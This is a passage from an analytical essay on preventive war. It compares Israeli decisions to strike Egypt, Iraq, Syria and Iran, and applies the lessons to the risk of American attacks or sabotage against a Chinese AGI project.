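Schweller could accept all of this, since he wrote in a note that a declining state acts on the power shift it perceives, whether or not the shift is real. But beliefs are better at explaining which leaders want to attack than which leaders do. Netanyahu was equally convinced of the danger from Iran in 2012, when he did not attack, and in 2025, when he did. George W. Bush invaded Iraq to remove a possible nuclear threat, but four years later he refused to bomb an actual reactor in Syria.

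### Comparing the explanations

The best test is to compare decisions in which some of the possible causes stayed the same.

| Comparison | Expected power shift | Expected cost of attacking | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Egypt: no attack in late 1955, war in 1956 | Similar | Much lower in 1956 | Ben-Gurion both times, but without Sharett in 1956 |
| Israel and Iran: no attack in 2012, war in 2025 | Probably larger in 2025 | Much lower in 2025 | Netanyahu both times |
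| Iraq's reactor in 1981: Begin for a raid, Peres against | The same | The same | Different beliefs |
| Syria's reactor in 2007: Israel attacked, the United States refused | Much larger for Israel | Uncertain for both | Different beliefs and different recent wars |

The losses a state expected from attacking, relative to the size of the shift in power, explain why states attacked or held back better than any other single factor. Expected losses fell relative to the shift before Israel attacked Egypt and again before it attacked Iran. The American decisions also fit, since attacking the Soviet Union or China risked a much wider war, while Iraq in 2003 looked easy to defeat. Beliefs are still needed to explain why politicians who faced the same risks disagreed. Much of the evidence is less reliable because it comes from participants who explained their decisions afterwards and had reason to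 describe them as careful calculations.

Democracy could still be one of the things that deter preventive war. Yet the ministers who held Israel back in 1955 and 2012 were thinking mainly about military losses and foreign reactions. They needed the power to refuse their leader, which ministers have in most democracies and ruling committees have in some autocracies. The Soviet Union had a collective leadership when it considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 and decided against it. To show that elections made the difference in Israel, a historian would need evidence that the ministers who refused feared the voters, and the record of both decisions contains very little.

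## What this implies for a democracy whose rival is close to AGI

American companies, and to a lesser degree Chinese ones, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some strategists expect the first country with AGI to gain a lasting military advantage. If American leaders believed that China would get there first, they would have a motive for preventive war like the one Israel had when Egypt acquired Soviet weapons and when Iran enriched uranium.

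Israel's record suggests that a democracy's decision to attack would depend mainly on how much its leaders expected to lose by attacking, compared with how much power they expected to lose by waiting. China has nuclear weapons, so an American bombing campaign against it is unlikely even if the expected shift in power is enormous. Secret sabotage is more likely, because democratic institutions have done least to restrain secret attacks.

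### The beliefs that make an attack more likely

The danger of preventive war over AGI depends heavily on what leaders believe about the technology, according to *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND. The newsletter Import AI quotes the study's four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well each means of prevention would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These are close to the conditions Levy gives for preventive war in general.

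Leaders would be more willing to attack if they thought AGI would bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most willing if they also expected the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice-president, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". In a policy exercise that RAND describes in *Infinite Potential*, players debated how China could endanger the United States if it reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such a lead would last, which suggests that they did not take the answer for granted.

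Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same result.

The second finding matters because when a rival is close to AGI, the democracy may be behind it or may already have AGI. A government that has AGI knows what the technology can do and may feel strong enough to act, while one that fears a rival's AGI has to guess what it can do. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union but also had too few bombs to be confident of winning. A country with AGI might not have a similar shortage, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring.

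### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of attack to keep the peace. They argued that a great power would disable a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would do so by secretly degrading the runs in which developers train new models or by physically damaging data centres. Each country would know this, so neither would dare to bid for dominance. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

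The proposal might solve the commitment problem. China cannot credibly promise not to exploit a future lead, but it would not need to promise this if it expected the United States to wreck any attempt to gain one. Debs and Monteiro's work on secret arming shows two ways this could go wrong. The threat does not deter a state that thinks it can finish unnoticed, and its rival may attack because it wrongly suspects a secret effort.

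Some attacks under this scheme would not be preventive in Levy's sense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also feared that developers might lose control of a superintelligent system. A government that sabotaged a Chinese project for that reason would be trying to stop an accident, and it would have the same reason to stop an American company.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the RAND researcher Philip Root used game theory to study the race to AGI. He found that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals, could create conditions for rival states to cooperate in keeping the technology from spreading. Rivals may therefore have ways to restrain each other besides threatening sabotage.

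### The case for restraint and resilience

Other RAND researchers think the threat would make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence also wouldn't be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence first could also prevent the attack. Each government would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance.

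The first objection is strong against bombing but weaker against cyberattacks, which could delay a project without destroying every site. Both carry the danger of a mistake.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its society and data centres harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with new defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Its strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country leads, rather than to win the race or slow it.

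Fearon's theory gives a reason to prefer resilience to promises. A state that gains an overwhelming lead can break its promises, as Mazarr partly concedes when he says there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Resilience gives a state less to fear from waiting, because it can survive its rival's lead. But some of the measures Mazarr recommends, such as hiding and dispersing AI facilities, would also make it harder for each country to see the other's progress.

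Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Powell's model supports Mazarr's inference, since a gradual shift in power is less likely to cause war than a sudden one. If the change were sudden, that protection would disappear.

### What Stokes proposed

Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, considers American attacks on China's AI industry in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He formally recommends that officials rehearse the decision in an exercise to find out in what circumstances and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. News coverage focused on his discussion of bombing data centres, but he does not recommend bombing them now.

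Stokes thinks the government should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run China's system if China is close to reaching AGI before the United States, or has already done so. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He also wants officials to work out in advance what intelligence would justify an attack, which sites to hit and how great the risk of a general war would be.

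Stokes also discusses less violent methods. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that the country that is behind could sabotage its rival's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also recommends that the United States prepare to try to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets AGI first. This option matters because a declining state that can catch up later has less reason to attack now.

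Stokes also doesn't assume that AGI would bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into wealth and military power, and he expects that this might sometimes be unworkable. He adds that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. Both points weaken the argument for a strike. A government would be risking war to prevent an advantage that AGI might not give its rival, and it might not notice when the rival reached AGI.

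The reaction in China shows a drawback of holding this debate in public. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported in a headline that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and the headline called the idea extremely reckless. Unlike Iraq before 2003, China could respond effectively to a warning by dispersing its data centres or strengthening their defences.

### Why China's nuclear weapons matter more than American voters

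The two-period example of preventive war shows how belief in a decisive AGI lead could overcome domestic restraint. In that example, a democracy whose chance of winning a war would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 stayed at peace because its voters would impose a penalty of 0.3 for an unprovoked war. Suppose its leaders believe that a rival with AGI would leave them no chance of winning. The rival could then take everything tomorrow, so peace is worth only today's stake of 1.0. War is still worth 1.2, so the democracy attacks.

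The expected length of the lead matters even more. In the last three rows of the table, the later chance of winning stays at zero. The third row extends the example to ten periods, and the fourth also raises the cost of war from 0.1 to 7, or seven-tenths of the total at stake.

| What leaders expect | Value of war now | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later chance of winning 0.4, two periods | 1.2 | 1.3 | peace |
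| No later chance, two periods | 1.2 | 1.0 | war |
| No later chance, ten periods | 7.6 | 1.0 | war |
| No later chance, ten periods, nuclear retaliation | 0.7 | 1.0 | peace |

In the third row, voters would have to impose a penalty of more than 6.9 to prevent the attack. They probably could not, since the worst they can normally do to a leader is end a career. In the fourth row, the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters the attack, and it would do so even without a domestic penalty if the cost of war were a little higher.

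The closest historical case is American restraint towards the Soviet Union after 1949, which had both moral and military causes. For the same reasons, the United States would probably not bomb China. That would be consistent with the claim that democratic great powers do not start preventive wars against rivals of comparable strength. But it would be poor evidence that democracy caused the restraint, because an American dictator would also have to fear China's missiles.

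In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI probably could not remove the fear of retaliation. A country can protect its nuclear forces with decoys, random movements and systems kept off computer networks, and an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

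If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons reduce the danger by making a preventive attack very harmful to the attacker and by limiting what the United States would lose by waiting. The later chance of zero in the table would then be much too pessimistic, at least for a war over national survival. China could still use AGI to gain influence in other disputes.

But leaders might not believe this. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI, even if their expectations are wrong. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Israel's record gives some reason to worry about such errors, since Begin probably overestimated the danger when he ordered the 1981 strike.

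### Why sabotage is more likely

The restraints Schweller described depend on voters bearing the burden of a war and knowing that their government wants one. A cyberattack on a Chinese training run would require no conscripts or new taxes. If it worked, Americans might never hear about it, and then only the few officials who knew could object on moral grounds.

The obvious precedent for a democracy whose rival is close to AGI is Israel's sabotage of Iraq's reactor core in 1979, in which voters had no say. Horschig's finding that assassinations outnumber airstrikes against nuclear programmes also suggests that such a democracy may act covertly.

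Sabotage is also hard to deter. Mueller identifies three ways to avert an attack on AI projects: making it fail, threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint. The victim can retaliate only if it knows who was responsible. Although it would be obvious who had bombed a data centre, sabotage that made a training run fail could look like an accident.

Yet sabotage might not stay limited. In Iraq, an air raid followed the sabotage, and Iraq then pursued a larger, secret weapons programme. China could respond to sabotage by moving its most advanced work to hidden sites, leaving American officials with less information and more reason to fear the worst. It could also sabotage American data centres in return. Syria kept quiet after the 2007 strike partly because it was too weak to want a war, and China would have less reason to stay quiet.

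An American president who authorised a small secret operation might therefore face a harder decision a year later, with the Chinese project still running. The record contains no example of a democracy in that position against a nuclear-armed equal, so nobody can say with much confidence whether it would stop there.

### How data centres differ from reactors

In 1981 and 2007 Israel needed to destroy only one building each time. China has many data centres, its own engineers and a large industrial economy. By Lobell's reasoning, an attacker would have to hit a wide range of targets, as Israel did in Iran in 2025. The attacker would then have to choose between covert sabotage and something close to a full war, because a single quick raid would not be enough.

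A reactor's purpose is also easier to identify than a data centre's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology uses distinctive facilities for a narrow set of purposes, while the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its computers are training a dangerous system or running a shopping service. Inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets to find out.

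Doubts about the evidence helped persuade Bush not to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007, and evidence that a rival is close to AGI would probably be even less certain. But uncertainty can also lead to war, as it did when his administration assumed the worst about Iraq. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, considers a long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than its arrival, and thinks faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage disagrees, arguing that competition already pushes companies to neglect safety and security.

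There is also no agreed threshold for AGI. With Iran, governments could at least argue about how enriched its uranium was and how many bombs the stockpile could make. AI systems may exceed people at programming long before they can manage a factory or plan a military campaign, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system was AGI. An attacker would find it hard to show that the danger was close enough to justify war. Leaders who wanted to attack could also choose whichever measure made the danger look most urgent.

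The most important difference may be that people can copy AI models. A trained model is a set of files, so a government that had copied them to a safe place would still have the model after an airstrike. Chinese developers already publish many of their best models for anyone to download, as Daniel Remler notes in *Red Lines*. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes how Chinese developers also gain unauthorised access to American models and use them to improve their own.

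This weakens the case for attack in two ways. A strike would destroy less of what matters, and a lead that others can copy will not last. Burdette and Demelash found that expecting a lasting lead was one of the beliefs that most encouraged an attack.

Bombing would still do some damage that China could not repair by copying a model. A country needs large numbers of advanced chips to train its next model or run many copies of its current one, and Chinese companies have fewer. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that American export controls and a lack of capital limit their computing power. Destroying chips that China could not easily replace might set it back by more time than stealing a model would save it. But the delay would have to be long to justify the risk of nuclear war, and estimates of how long the 2025 attack delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged only from several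 months to a few years.

### Who is behind

In September 2026 the most advanced American AI models were some months ahead of China's, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The true gap could be larger or smaller, because companies in either country may have stronger models that they have not released. Neither government can be sure what the other country's laboratories are holding back, and one such model could reverse a lead measured in months.

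Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along lines of progress other than AGI, partly because of the constraints on them and partly because of government policy. Stokes finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If Chinese leaders also see AI as one source of power among several, they may feel less pressure to attack the United States than American theories predict.

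If the United States is ahead, China has the stronger preventive motive, and Schweller's theory offers no reason to expect restraint from a non-democracy. The threat of nuclear retaliation would deter China as it would the United States, but Chinese leaders might also find sabotage attractive. For American leaders, the more immediate question may be whether to attack to keep a lead, the situation Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous.

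American estimates of the danger may not be impartial. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology leaders, investors and foundations, including Schmidt, seem to have shaped the Biden administration's view that the United States had to stop China from reaching AGI first. AI companies know the most about how close AGI is, but they benefit when the government treats their work as a matter of national survival. In Israel's cases, the main estimates came from intelligence agencies, whose chiefs sometimes argued against an attack.

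So far the United States has tried to slow China and build faster, rather than use force. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a "narrow window" to pull ahead, and estimate that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. Schweller's model predicts that a democracy facing a rising non-democracy will build up its own strength and look for allies, which is close to what the United States has done. Democracy need not be the reason, since these measures are also much safer than attacking a nuclear power.

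### Iran's attacks on data centres

Data centres have already become targets in war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest new sites to become high-value targets in future conflicts.

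Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it hit commercial facilities rather than a project to build AGI, so its attacks reveal little about whether a state would start a preventive war over AI. But they show that a much weaker country can damage such facilities with drones, so the United States could not assume that its own data centres would be safe if it bombed China's. China could choose from many American sites, including some in countries that the United States would find hard to defend.

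The attacks may also have made striking data centres seem more normal. Bombing one in peacetime would still be new, but it would not be the first time anyone had treated a data centre as a military target.

### Who could stop an American attack

An American president might not need much public consent. Trump attacked Iran in February 2026 without a vote in Congress, and a cyberattack would attract far less attention than the military build-up before that war.

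In Tomz and Weeks's experiment, about half of the Americans favoured bombing a non-democracy's nuclear sites, which is a rough guide to how voters might react to open strikes. Support for bombing Chinese data centres would probably be lower if people understood that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Americans also wanted evidence of hidden weapons before the invasion of Iraq. A president could show voters photographs of a data centre, but would find it much harder to prove what was running inside.

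Officials who expect heavy losses are more likely than voters to stop a leader from launching an attack, as Netanyahu found in 2012. An American president can dismiss cabinet members and does not need their votes, so their objections would carry less formal weight than those of Israeli ministers. Officials would also find it harder to object to sabotage, which seems to risk little when the decision is made and may involve only a handful of people.
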